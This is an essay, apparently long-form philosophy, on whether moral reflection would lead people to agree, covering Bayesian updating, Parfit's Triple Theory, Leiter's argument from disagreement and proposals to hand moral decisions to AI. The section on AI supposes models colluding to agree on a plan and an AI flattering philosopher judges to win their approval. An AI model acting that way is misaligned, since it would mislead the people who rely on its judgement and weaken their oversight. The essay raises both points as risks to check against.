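More exactly, let P and Q be the two people's probabilities, and suppose they give probability zero to exactly the same events. After both have seen the evidence x₁, …, xₙ, consider the largest gap between P(E | x₁, …, xₙ) and Q(E | x₁, …, xₙ) across all events E that the full infinite sequence of evidence would settle. Each person assigns probability 1 to this gap shrinking towards zero as n grows.

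Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Dana thinks there is a 90% chance that it favours heads, and Eric thinks there is a 10% chance. Each head doubles the odds that it favours heads, and each tail halves them. Once they have seen ten more heads than tails, the odds have grown 1,024-fold, from 9:1 to 9,216:1 for Dana and from 1:9 to about 114:1 for Eric, so both are more than 99% sure that the coin favours heads. If Eric had started with a probability of zero, no number of heads would have changed it.

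The conditions are often reasonable for empirical questions. People can watch the same coin tosses, they mostly agree on what each hypothesis predicts, and they can avoid ruling anything out in advance. Even so, the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes, and it might take longer than anyone has.

In ethics it is much less clear what the evidence is. Suppose Dana and Eric both start with even odds on whether anything besides welfare matters. They consider ten cases like Transplant, and each time both feel certain that it would be wrong to kill one person to save five. Dana thinks such a feeling is twice as likely if something besides welfare matters. Eric thinks evolution would have produced it either way. If they treat the cases as independent, Dana ends up at 1,024 to 1 that something besides welfare matters, and Eric stays at even odds. They now disagree, even though they began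 with the same opinion about welfare, saw the same evidence and updated flawlessly.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Dana and Eric don't rule out the same possibilities. Dana gives no chance to a world in which only welfare matters but these feelings keep coming at the same rate forever, whereas Eric thinks our world may be like that. A moral realist could say that one of them is wrong about how strongly such feelings support a moral claim. That may be true, but more feelings of the same kind won't show which one is wrong, and the theorem assumes that they have already settled this.

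In *The Argument from Moral Disagreement*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Notre Dame, Rupprecht (2023) raises a related doubt about reflective equilibrium. Some realists explain away moral disagreement by saying that the people who disagree didn't form their views by this method. Rupprecht answers that this works only if the method would make them agree, and that it probably wouldn't. If it did so only under idealized conditions, that wouldn't help these realists much, since they want to show that people can actually discover moral facts.

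But Rupprecht also rejects Leiter's view that the absence of objective reasons for action best explains philosophers' disagreement. She thinks a better explanation is that they have different evidence. If so, pooling it might bring them closer together, as it did with the coin. But facts and arguments are easier to share than how convincing a case seems after years of thinking about it. Dana can tell Eric that the verdict in Transplant still feels certain to her, but he has to decide how much her report should count.

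## The reply that ethics is young and its theories may agree

Derek Parfit worried about moral disagreement for most of his career and gave two of the best reasons to hope it will end. At the close of *Reasons and Persons* he argued that people have only just begun to work on ethics without religion. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that the best versions of the leading moral theories already agree about which acts are wrong. Other philosophers now hope that AI will make the moral progress humans haven't made.

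### How young is ethics?

The blog post *Parfit on the Birth of Ethics* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Parfit asked how many people had made non-religious ethics their life's work. He thought Buddha and Confucius might count, along with a few ancient Greeks and Romans, but he found nobody else for more than a thousand years. Hume and Sidgwick came later. Most of the atheists who became professional moral philosophers after Sidgwick wrote about what moral words mean, not about which acts are right. On Parfit's count, many people began studying non-religious ethics systematically only in the 1960s. He thought belief in God had held moral reasoning back. He concluded that we can't yet predict whether everyone will come to agree, as people do in mathematics, so it is "not irrational to have high hopes".

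Leiter (2009), in *Is “Secular Moral Theory” Really Relatively Young?*, asked readers of his blog whether secular ethics really is young. He pointed out that an introductory ethics course may well begin with Aristotle, while no physics course begins with Aristotle's physics. Even if we skip the Middle Ages, secular ethics has had about 250 years to develop, and secular biology has made far more progress in about 150.

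Some readers answered that Aristotle wasn't secular, because he compared the happiest human life to the life of the gods. But Newton wrote about God too, and physicists use his laws without sharing his theology. If we judge ethics the same way, a good deal of Greek ethics counts as secular. Epicurus is a clear case, since he thought the gods took no interest in human affairs, and he didn't base his case for pleasure on them.

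China and India also had ethical debates that were at least partly secular. In the fifth century BC, Mozi argued that people should care about everyone impartially and should judge customs by whether they do any good. He also appealed to the will of Heaven, but many of his arguments work without it. Yang Zhu, as his critics describe him, put preserving one's own life first. Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, attacked both and held that we owe more to our parents than to strangers. In India, the Buddhists did not believe in a creator god, and the Cārvāka school rejected karma and the afterlife as well. In about the eighth century, the Buddhist monk Śāntideva asked why he should protect his future self from suffering but not other people, when he now felt neither his own future suffering nor theirs. Parfit used much the same argument against egoism some 1,200 years later.

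Both optimists and pessimists can use this history. When a medieval monk and a modern English atheist arrive at the same argument, the argument looks more like a discovery than a local custom. But philosophers in the Chinese debate defended impartial benefit, self-interest and special obligations, and Sidgwick was still trying to reconcile much the same positions in Victorian Cambridge. If religion were the main cause of moral disagreement, we would expect cultures with different religions to have different ethical disputes.

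Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, also doubts that religion was the obstacle. Catholic thinkers borrowed much of their ethics from Aristotle because they believed that human reason could discover what is good. Non-religious people also disagree among themselves about justice and equality. Rosen adds that the modern agreement against slavery replaced an ancient agreement in its favour that was about as widespread. This change was a great improvement, but it hardly increased agreement.

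Alastair Norcross, a consequentialist who replied to Leiter, thinks ethics is even younger than Parfit supposed. He argued that atheists grow up in cultures that Christianity has shaped, and then test their theories against intuitions they absorbed there. Truly secular ethics would have to stop relying on such intuitions, so it has hardly begun. This may be right, but someone would have to decide which intuitions to distrust, and a Kantian would probably choose differently from Norcross.

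Another reader suggested counting hours of work instead of years, which supports Parfit's reply. About a fifth of the philosophers who completed the 2020 PhilPapers survey named normative ethics as a specialisation. If the same share of everyone the organisers invited from English-speaking countries did, about 1,200 of them worked on it, many only part of the time. ATLAS, a single experiment at the CERN physics laboratory, has about 3,000 scientific authors.

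But a small or young field can still reach agreement if it has a way to settle questions. Only about 200 people attended the first International Congress of Mathematicians in 1897, and they mostly agreed about which theorems had been proved. Genome sequencing is younger than ethics, even on Parfit's count, and it has advanced very quickly. So the youth of ethics is a good reason not to read too much into its lack of agreement so far, but not a reason to expect agreement later.

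Avi Craimer, another of Leiter's readers, thought Parfit's hopes rested more on a new way of working than on secularism. Since the 1970s, moral philosophers have tested complex principles against particular cases and largely set metaethics aside. As a result, Craimer said, consequentialists have absorbed many of their rivals' claims, and hybrid theories have become common. Leiter asked in reply why agreement at this middle level should matter more than disagreement about foundations.

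### Three climbers on one mountain

Parfit's most ambitious attempt at agreement began as a shorter work called *Climbing the Mountain*, according to the review of *On What Matters, Volume III* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. McNaughton and Rawling explain in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* that the image is of three climbers, each standing for a theory, who set out by different routes and realise at the top that they were all heading for the same summit.

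- **Kantian contractualism:** everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. This is Parfit's revision of Kant's rule that people should act only on maxims they could will as universal laws.
- **Scanlon's contractualism:** an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed this theory.
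- **Rule consequentialism:** everyone ought to follow the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best. Parfit calls these principles "optimific".

Parfit combined them into what he called the Triple Theory. *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics* (Hooker, 2021) sets out much of the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows.

1. What a person could rationally will depends on their reasons. They have reasons to favour themselves, reasons to favour people close to them, and impartial reasons to care about everyone. Moral reasons don't count at this stage, because the point is to find out what morality requires.
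2. The strongest impartial reasons favour the optimific principles.
3. Someone who chooses principles for everyone, everywhere and for all time affects an enormous number of people. Her reasons to favour herself and her friends are therefore not strong enough to make choosing the optimific principles irrational.
4. There are no other principles that everyone would have enough reason to choose.
5. So Kantian contractualism and rule consequentialism support the same principles.
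6. If these are the only principles that everyone could rationally choose, nobody could reasonably reject them. So Scanlon's theory supports them too.

In one of Parfit's cases, one person is stranded on a rock and five others on another. A rescuer can reach only one rock before the tide covers both. Parfit thinks the person who is alone would have enough reason to choose a principle requiring rescuers to save the larger group, though she need not be irrational if she chose differently. She would die under that principle, but if everyone accepted it, it would save a great many people over the centuries.

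Parfit's argument depends on everyone having impartial reasons, whatever they want. On the Humean view of practical reason, a person who cared about nobody else would have no such reasons, so she might not be able to rationally choose a principle under which she would die. Philosophers who hold the Humean view are especially likely to be consequentialists, so Parfit's account of reasons may put off many of the consequentialists he hoped to reconcile with Kantians.

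Parfit knew he needed objective reasons, and he defended them at great length. But he was far less conciliatory about metaethics than about moral theory. In his review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mark Schroeder notes that Parfit accused Bernard Williams of lacking the concept of a reason and made similar claims about several other leading philosophers. Schroeder objects that this removes as much agreement as disagreement, since people who don't share Parfit's concepts can't agree with him either.

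### Objections to the Triple Theory

Parfit's climbers do not include act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own results, or virtue ethicists. These are large omissions, because virtue ethics was the most popular single answer in the PhilPapers survey, and consequentialists have more often judged acts directly than through rules. Act and rule consequentialists can disagree about Transplant, because a rule consequentialist can point out that people would be terrified of hospitals if surgeons accepted a rule allowing them to kill patients for their organs.

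Hooker thinks Parfit could have included more theories. Common-sense morality includes duties to keep promises, help others and look after one's family, and it supports much the same rules as Parfit's three theories. Adding it would make a Quadruple Theory, and also adding the best version of virtue ethics might make a Quintuple one.

Act consequentialism is harder to include. In a third volume, published in 2017, Parfit considered a version on which acts such as breaking a promise are bad in themselves, so that breaking a promise could be wrong even if it made people slightly better off. This version is closer to common sense but still conflicts with it. If killing is bad in itself, five killings are presumably worse than one, so the surgeon should still kill a patient if that would stop five other surgeons from killing theirs. Parfit went on to argue that rule consequentialism is more plausible.

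Parfit also had to revise the theories he did include. Scanlon let people object to a principle only for its effects on single individuals, not for its combined effects on a group. In his well-known example, a worker trapped in a television station's transmitter room is getting painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. No single viewer has as strong an objection as the worker does, so on Scanlon's view we should rescue him however many people are watching. A consequentialist who adds up benefits might have to say that the enjoyment of enough viewers outweighs his pain. Parfit dropped Scanlon's restriction, arguing that it has implausible implications, but many contractualists consider it one of the theory's main attractions.

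Parfit changed Kant's theory even more. Rosen points out that Parfit gives up Kant's account of freedom, his belief that people can deserve to suffer, and most of his judgements about particular acts. Rosen also doubts that Kant was a contractualist. In a translation that Parfit quotes, Kant says the victim of a lying promise cannot "agree to" it. Rosen argues that the German verb, *einstimmen*, describes the way two watches agree and has nothing to do with consent.

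Schroeder contrasts Parfit with Sidgwick, who tried to lead his opponents to utilitarianism using only principles already central to their own approach. Parfit relies on views about reasons and value that Kantians may well reject. According to Schroeder, Parfit therefore shows only that rule consequentialism matches a principle that Kantians needn't believe, and that is better than their own only by standards they don't accept. Leiter noticed a similar pattern before the book came out, writing in his essay for the National Humanities Center that utilitarians have become adept at accommodating Kantian intuitions, but in ways that Kantians usually find unpersuasive.

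The Times Higher Education review of *On What Matters, Volumes I and II* adds that the more Parfit changes the theories, the less exciting their convergence is. Parfit answers that when the most plausible theories have very similar implications, we have reason to think we are making progress and should keep revising them.

The theories may agree for a simpler reason. Parfit worked by reflective equilibrium, and Hooker notes that this method favours whichever version of a theory best fits our intuitions. Theories that start from different principles can be expected to have similar implications once they have been adjusted to fit the same intuitions. If this is right, the Triple Theory is evidence that the people who find it attractive share many intuitions about right and wrong, but much weaker evidence that people with other intuitions would come to agree with them.

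Parfit printed essays by four critics in his second volume. The New York Review of Books names them as Susan Wolf, Barbara Herman, Allen Wood and Scanlon himself, who called his essay "How I Am Not a Kantian". Wolf suggested that each theory captures something important, and that there might be a range of mountains instead of a single peak. Parfit replied that it would be a tragedy if there were no single true morality. In the passage that Rosen quotes, Parfit accepted that there might be several true principles and no supreme one. But he thought that if we could not resolve our disagreements, we would have reason to doubt that any principles were true.

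Even if philosophers succeeded in reconciling the theories, people could agree about which acts are wrong without agreeing about why, and that sort of agreement might not last. For example, if technology changed which rules do the most good, a rule consequentialist might no longer have a reason to keep a promise, while Scanlon could still say that breaking it is hard to justify to the person who relied on it.

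The other gap matters more for the long-run future. Under the Triple Theory, everyone should follow the principles that would make things go best, but as Rosen points out, the theory doesn't define "best". A hedonist and someone who values knowledge for its own sake could both accept every step of Parfit's argument and still choose different principles, because they want different futures.

### Whether AI could settle what philosophers cannot

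Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the future of AI, suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people are bad at philosophy. In a remark that Forethought quotes, he compared our most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs". If he is right, philosophers' failure to agree shows little about where better thinkers would end up.

But human brains did not evolve to do advanced mathematics either, and mathematicians agree about a great deal, partly because they can break a proof into steps so small that checking each one takes no great ability. By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures, and computers had checked the proofs line by line. People could therefore accept results they could not have found and might not be able to follow.

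A computer could check moral arguments too, if someone wrote them in a formal language. It could confirm that the three population principles imply the Repugnant Conclusion, but not that anyone should accept the principles. Justin Clarke-Doane, who also replied to Leiter, said that mathematicians' agreement is likewise largely about what follows from their axioms, and that it is much less clear that they agree about which axioms are true.

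This rarely troubles mathematicians, because the usual axioms settle most of the questions they work on. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is an exception. The standard axioms neither prove nor refute it, and experts disagree about whether it has a true answer. Many disputes in moral theory resemble this exception, because philosophers agree that an argument is valid but disagree about its premises.

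AI could still help in other ways, such as finding out which animals feel pain or what a policy would do, and pointing out contradictions that people would admit as soon as they saw them. Researchers might also test AI on past disputes. They could train an AI only on texts written before 1700, have it reflect, and see whether it condemned slavery. If such AIs reliably reached conclusions that most people accepted only centuries later, we would have some reason to trust them on questions that are still open. But we would have to judge the test results by our own moral views, and we could not check the AIs' answers this way on open questions such as whether pleasure is the only good.

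Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a philosophy blogger who wrote *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* while visiting Forethought, goes much further. The author thinks people should eventually let AIs make most important decisions, but only after the AIs have shown that they are trustworthy, have stable preferences, and are good at philosophy. The author concedes that ethics doesn't seem verifiable in the way many other subjects are, but sees decent odds that AI will eventually solve even the hardest ethical questions.

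Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing whether AIs are good at philosophy by designing benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better than the best humans. Philosophers could probably recognise a useful distinction or a powerful new objection, whichever side it helped, but they would find it harder to agree that an AI had reached the right conclusion. On a panel with equal numbers of deontologists, consequentialists and virtue ethicists, two-thirds of the judges would start out disagreeing with an AI that defended any one of the three theories. An AI that learned to win the judges' approval might also only be good at telling philosophers what they like to hear.

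The essay also proposes handing power to AIs only if the leading models from several companies agree on a plan and investigators check that they have not colluded. This is mainly a safeguard against one company taking control. The models' agreement would be fairly weak evidence about ethics, because they would have learned from many of the same texts and could share mistakes without colluding. Condorcet's theorem likewise gives little support to a majority whose members copied one another.

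The essay doesn't assume that reflection would lead everyone to the same moral views. If there are no moral facts, it says AIs should follow a compromise, as if each moral theory had seats in a parliament in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. The essay quotes a similar hedge from Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow the true universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, it wants Claude to follow any consensus that would emerge as humanity's moral traditions grew in ways people endorsed. Failing that, it wants Claude to follow the ideals in the statement itself, as people committed to them would refine them.

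Even if an AI found the right answer, people might not accept it. Forethought imagines trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. Computer checking lets people trust a theorem they don't understand, but so far they have no equally good reason to trust a moral conclusion that seems alien to them.

### Whether more reflection would spread people out

Forethought thinks more reflection could even increase disagreement. People today may hold similar views only because nobody has moved far from their shared starting point, like Forethought's two walkers after ten metres. Forethought illustrates this with a diagram of random walks, in which views start at one point and gradually scatter.

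How far apart people get depends on how they walk. The table shows the typical distance between two people who start together and take one-metre steps.

| How they walk | Distance apart after 10 steps | Distance apart after 161,000 steps (100 miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, in directions 10 degrees apart | 1.7 metres | 28 kilometres |
| In a new random direction at every step | 4.5 metres | 570 metres |
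| At random, but each step also takes them 1% of the way to a shared destination | 4.3 metres | 10 metres |

If people walk at random, the typical distance between two of them after n steps is √(2n) metres, so they keep separating, but more and more slowly. If they share a destination, they stop separating once they are about ten metres apart, wherever the destination is. But after ten steps, people with a shared destination are only about 20 centimetres closer together than people without one. If human beings have only just begun to reflect, as both Parfit and Forethought believe, we can infer little from the amount of agreement today about whether reflection has a destination.

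Reflection could lead people to the same moral views if there were moral truths that they could detect and were moved by. A shared human psychology could have the same effect, though its influence would weaken if people redesigned their own minds. Forethought adds that people might rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. Reflection could also lead people to settle into several groups with different views. In Freivogel's simulation, thousands of starting points led to a few dozen equilibria.

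To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could train some AIs to begin as convinced Kantians and others as utilitarians or Confucians, give them different methods of reflection, and keep them from communicating. Forethought expects that each person will eventually be able to run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years and starting from a different point. If nearly all of these ended in the same place, especially one that nobody had expected, that would be strong evidence of a destination. If the results depended on the starting point, or on the order of the arguments as they did for Anna, that would be evidence against one. The AI experiments would be less informative about people than the simulations, because AIs might share a destination that humans lack.

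Researchers could also follow people as they study ethics, to see whether those who start on opposite sides move closer together. Existing surveys give mixed evidence. Specialists agree more than other philosophers do on several moral questions, but ethicists are more divided than professors in other departments about eating meat. Parfit's hopes would be better supported if new arguments regularly persuaded people on every side, or if moral disputes shrank whenever people settled the facts behind them. Evidence for Forethought's doubts would be that philosophers' agreement on some questions kept leading to new questions that divided them, or that people who altered their own minds came to want things that made no sense to anyone else.

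## How far the disagreement should change our minds about convergence

Nobody has run these experiments yet, so philosophers' disagreement is still some of the best evidence about where reflection leads. We can use a little probability theory to be more precise about how much this disagreement should change our minds.

### Weighing the disagreement

Bayes' rule is a theorem about how confident someone should be in a claim after learning some evidence. Let C be the claim that reflection would converge, N the claim that it would not, and D the lasting disagreement among moral philosophers. In its odds form, the rule is

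P(C | D) / P(N | D) = P(C) / P(N) × P(D | C) / P(D | N)

To update the odds on convergence in light of the disagreement, we multiply our starting odds by the probability of the disagreement if reflection would converge, divided by its probability if reflection would not.

Disagreement is what we would expect if reflection didn't converge, but that alone doesn't make it strong evidence against convergence. Nearly everyone with pneumonia has a cough, but a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia because so many people without pneumonia also have one. Similarly, if philosophers would probably still disagree today even if reflection led everyone to the same place, their disagreement is weak evidence against convergence.

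Suppose someone starts at even odds that reflection would converge. She gives the disagreement a probability of 0.95 if reflection would not converge and 0.5 if it would. (The 0.95 falls short of 1 because philosophers who share a culture might agree for a while even if they would eventually disagree.) Her new odds on convergence are 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53 to 1, so her confidence falls from 50% to about 34%. The numbers in this section are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones.

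The table gives her final confidence in convergence for other starting points and other probabilities, keeping the 0.95 fixed.

| Probability of disagreement if reflection would converge | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 49% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 34% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 10% | 30% |

The disagreement hardly matters in the top row but is strong evidence against convergence in the bottom row. The 0.95 makes much less difference, since lowering it to 0.8 would raise the 34% only to 38%.

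We can apply the rule again when new evidence arrives, but we should count only what is new. Anyone who had seen the 2009 PhilPapers survey could have predicted most of the 2020 one, so it would be a mistake to treat them as separate pieces of evidence and go from 50% to 34% and then to 22%.

Agreement among ethicists is also evidence for convergence. They largely agree about capital punishment and factory farming, though their shared politics might have produced some of that agreement whether or not reflection converges. If the agreement had a probability of 0.8 given convergence and 0.6 otherwise, confidence in convergence would recover from 34% to about 41%.

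### How far philosophers are from ideal reflection

The probability that philosophers would still disagree, even if reflection would eventually converge, depends mainly on how well they have reflected so far. Leiter thinks they have reflected about as well as anyone could expect. He says they had training and time, and many of the great ones were rich or cared little about money, so they had no crass interest in the answer. If he is right, convergence should have begun to show by now, and 0.1 is a reasonable figure. Parfit thought that secular ethics had barely started, which suggests something more like 0.9. Two people could start at even odds on convergence, accept the same history, surveys and theorem, and end up with probabilities of 10% and 49% because they disagree about this one number.

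Someone undecided between these pictures might give each an even chance. The probability of disagreement if reflection would converge is then 0.5, the average of 0.1 and 0.9, and her probability that reflection converges ends up at 34%. But if reflection does converge, the disagreement was nine times as likely on Parfit's picture as on Leiter's. So if she still believes in convergence after seeing the disagreement, she should think it about 90% likely that philosophers are still far from reflecting well.

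The number also depends on what counts as ideal reflection. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, notes a difficulty for realists who predict agreement under ideal conditions. No human can meet conditions that require something like omniscience, but people will obviously still disagree under conditions that are easy to meet. If the conditions are very demanding, today's disagreement is hardly evidence against convergence, but convergence would then be little guide to where anyone's actual reflection will lead.

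Some philosophers have looked for existing disagreements that ignorance, bias and irrationality do not seem to explain. Fitzpatrick discusses two examples from John Doris, Stephen Stich, Alexandra Plakias and colleagues. In research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, white southerners in the United States were more likely than white northerners to call violence in response to an insult extremely justified. The research also compared employers' responses to two fictitious job applicants. One had killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, and the other had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the applicant who had killed, while northern employers treated the two alike.

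The other example is a story about a town where a deadly riot will break out unless the authorities punish someone for a murder, so they frame an innocent man. American students tended to say this was wrong, while Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers about how much suffering each choice would cause.

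Fitzpatrick replies that most everyday moral judgements are quick intuitions that people have hardly examined. For instance, people condemn consensual sex between siblings but cannot explain why it is wrong. People who have reflected so little would probably disagree even if reflection converged, so their disagreement is weak evidence against convergence. Leiter relies on philosophers instead because he thinks they come closest to ideal conditions.

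The story of the riot still suggests that reflection may be unable to correct some differences in how people weigh values they share. As Fitzpatrick says, both groups seemed to care about individual liberty and harmony in the community, but they differed over how to trade one off against the other.

### Leiter's argument from Nietzsche

Leiter concludes that there are no moral facts. He takes the idea from Nietzsche, who credited the Sophists, professional teachers in ancient Greece, with noticing that people can build a plausible-looking case for any morality. In his essay for the National Humanities Center, Leiter argues that philosophers' psychological needs explain their disagreement better than moral facts do.

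He says realists must add moral facts to the world, although he thinks we don't need such facts to explain anything else. They must also suppose that many able philosophers have failed to detect these facts for centuries. Meanwhile, scientists from very different cultures have come to agree about the fundamental laws of physics.

In a reply below the essay, Paul Katsafanas pointed out that people also have strong psychological needs to believe in God, and that philosophers have built arguments for conflicting views about God. Nietzsche still thought it a plain fact that God does not exist. So explaining people's views by their needs doesn't show that there is nothing to be right about. Wedgwood, in another reply, added that some questions are just very hard. Historians have argued for at least fifty years about whether the English Reformation was imposed from above or grew from below, and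 nobody concludes from this that it has no true history.

Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, examines ten ways of arguing from moral disagreement against realism. He is a realist, and he concludes that disagreement on its own counts for almost nothing against his view. Some of the arguments fail quickly. For example, the ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we reject it, but we can't infer from this whether there is a truth about slavery, because the Greeks may have been wrong.

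Enoch takes arguments like Leiter's more seriously, but says that realists can easily explain disagreement in other ways. He puts most weight on self-interest. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries ought to give almost all their money to famine relief. Anyone who agreed would have to give up nearly everything they own or admit to being a terrible person, so it is no surprise that few people do. Mathematicians seldom have so much to lose, which helps explain why they disagree less.

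This explains the near-universal rejection of Singer's conclusion better than it explains the split over moral theory. Well-paid philosophers all have much the same reason to want Singer to be wrong. That could bias the whole profession against his conclusion, but it wouldn't divide philosophers into consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists. It is also hard to see how anyone benefits from a particular verdict on Transplant.

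Rupprecht's explanation, that philosophers have different evidence, could account for that split. But it gives us reason to expect lasting disagreement only if they can't share their evidence.

Enoch also argues that the best explanation of the disagreement depends partly on what we believed beforehand. Someone with good independent reasons for realism can reasonably prefer an explanation that preserves it. In Bayes' rule, those reasons go into the starting odds. This limits the case Leiter can make against realism from disagreement alone, and it equally limits the case anyone can make from disagreement against convergence.

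Disagreement is still better evidence against convergence than against moral truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the existence of moral facts does not by itself predict that people will agree. We must also assume that people could discover those facts in favourable conditions. The claim that reflection converges needs no such assumption. If it is true, philosophers should agree once they have reflected well enough. So a realist can answer Leiter and still expect disagreement to last, as Enoch does. He thinks careful reflection might remove some disagreement, but finds it highly implausible that it would remove all of it.

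### Whether the argument undermines itself

Philosophers disagree about metaethics too. If their lasting disagreement about morality shows there are no moral facts, their lasting disagreement about Leiter's conclusion seems to show there is no fact about whether he is right. Enoch thinks this makes it very hard to construct a successful argument from disagreement against moral facts. Wedgwood adds that ever since Plato wrote about Protagoras, philosophers have disputed whether any meaningful questions lack objective answers.

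Leiter answers that the more specific question, whether disagreement among moral philosophers supports scepticism, is new, and he credits the philosopher Don Loeb with raising it explicitly in 1998. If philosophers go on disagreeing about it, he thinks the most likely reason is that people who have built careers on moral theory don't want to hear that it has no subject matter. But realists can argue in the same way that if professional bias can keep able philosophers from seeing the truth about metaethics, some kind of bias can also keep them from seeing the truth about ethics.

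Leiter is also willing to extend his scepticism to much of the rest of philosophy, following Nietzsche's suggestion that philosophers build their metaphysics to serve their moral aims. Michael Ridge, who also replied, could not believe that moral aims drive people's views on the nature of time.

The claim that reflection doesn't converge avoids this problem. It can be true that reflection would never bring everyone to agree about ethics even if some people would go on wrongly expecting convergence however long they reflected. Still, we should arguably hold a conclusion less firmly when able people reject it, which gives optimists and pessimists equal reason to avoid the extreme rows of the table.

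### What people can claim to know now

McGrath, whose argument from peer disagreement the encyclopedia also describes, concludes instead that your view isn't knowledge if a peer rejects it. A peer is someone about as well placed as you are to judge the question. She applies this to heavily disputed issues such as capital punishment and eating meat. She doesn't count outliers as peers, so the argument works only where informed opinion is fairly evenly balanced. Boespflug's surveys suggest that informed opinion on capital punishment isn't fairly evenly balanced.

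Whatever its scope, the argument is about what people may claim to know today, which is a separate question from whether they would agree after more reflection. An example that Enoch uses for another purpose shows the difference. Joan and John are equally good at arithmetic, and they get different answers to the same long calculation. For now neither can claim to know the answer, but we would expect them to agree after checking their work. Conversely, two friends who have never thought about population ethics don't yet disagree about it, but they might as soon as they start.

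Enoch argues that when Joan and John get different answers to a sum, we assume at least one of them has made a mistake, even if nobody can find it, because we already believe the sum has only one right answer. A realist can assume the same about two people who disagree about morality and seem equally blameless. This protects realism from the objection that careful people disagree, but they may never find the mistake.

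### If there are moral truths, and if there are not

The starting odds have been arbitrary so far. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give an argument for setting them fairly low. They think most people probably wouldn't both reach the same moral view and act on it, whether or not moral realism is true.

Suppose first that realism is true and moral truths don't depend on what people want. We then have little reason to expect the two to match, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the correct view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. If externalists are right that moral judgements need not motivate, everyone might come to believe the correct view without being moved to act on it, as may happen when people accept that they ought to give to charity and then keep the money. If internalists are right that moral beliefs always motivate, people may prefer not to acquire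 inconvenient ones, which may be why some people dislike being lectured about giving.

The ethics professors often condemned eating meat but ate it about as often as their colleagues, which is some evidence of this gap between belief and action. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that growing wealth will be enough to close the gap, though they take seriously the argument that as people get richer, even those who care only slightly about doing good will eventually run out of things they would rather spend money on. They estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes could earn each year.

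The idea that moral truth would be alien is less secure. It fits best with non-naturalism. Many naturalists think moral facts are largely about what makes human lives go well, and people already care about that. Paul Bloomfield, another realist who replied to Leiter, listed moral claims that few people dispute, such as that we have a reason to treat people well if they have treated us well. If claims like these are true, at least some of morality is familiar. But Moorhouse and MacAskill are mainly concerned with the best possible future, which raises questions that few people have considered, so the unfamiliar parts matter more to their argument.

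Realism would also support convergence more strongly if people could experience value directly. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the view that having a good experience inclines a person to believe that it is good. If so, people could learn the truth and come to care about it at the same time. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the view some credence, but warn that the best experiences might be available only to minds very unlike ours.

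Now suppose that realism is false. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. People's preferences conflict, partly because each person cares especially about whether they themselves starve. On a more sophisticated kind, one outcome is better than another if you would prefer it after idealized reflection. People would then converge if there were one correct way to idealize, but anyone who doubts that morality is objective has little reason to believe in an objectively correct procedure. If people instead reflect in whatever way each of them favours, their methods can differ in many respects, and each difference could lead them to different conclusions.

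The obvious reply is that people's similarities could lead them to agree even if moral facts play no part. Enoch notes that Sharon Street, who discussed the ideally coherent Caligula, uses evolution to explain much of the agreement we already see. Natural selection would have favoured people who thought they had reason to stay alive, look after their families and return favours, whether or not these beliefs were true. If a shared nature can produce this much agreement before people reflect, it might produce more afterwards.

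This is a good reply, but some of the attitudes that evolution gave us set people against one another. Two mothers may agree completely that parents should put their own children first, but if a good school has one place left, each will want it for her own child. Their goals conflict even though they accept the same principle, and reflection would bring those goals together only if it made the mothers more impartial. Sidgwick could not show that reason requires impartiality.

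People with the same nature can also acquire different values from different circumstances. Nisbett and Cohen trace the southern attitude to insults to settlers from herding regions, such as parts of Scotland, where a reputation for violent revenge helped protect a man's cattle. A southerner who learned this might decide that the attitude no longer served its purpose. He might also find that he now values honour for its own sake, and the history would not show that he was mistaken.

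Moorhouse and MacAskill have shown that neither realism nor anti-realism guarantees convergence, but not that either rules it out. We can use their argument to choose a starting probability for convergence. Suppose someone gives realism a 50% chance. If it is true, she thinks there is a 60% chance that reflection would lead people to the same beliefs, and a 50% chance that they would then be moved by them, so she gives convergence a 30% chance. If realism is false, she gives shared human nature a 10% chance of producing convergence. Overall she starts at 20%, and after accounting for the disagreement among philosophers she ends somewhere between 3% and 19%. Someone who thinks shared human nature is more likely to produce convergence might raise the 10% to 50%. He would start at 40% and, using the middle row's figure of 0.5, end at a little over a quarter.

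## What follows for trusting one ruler's reflection

Some readers of Forethought's drafts would trust a global dictator to find and pursue the good. They are assuming that the dictator will reflect on values, reflect well, arrive at good values, and then act on them, which may mean giving up whatever made power attractive in the first place. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume for the sake of argument that nothing would stop a willing ruler from bringing about a great future. Even then, a ruler could use AI to cure diseases and build cities for a thousand years without ever asking it whether his values were good.

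### The chance of a like-minded ruler

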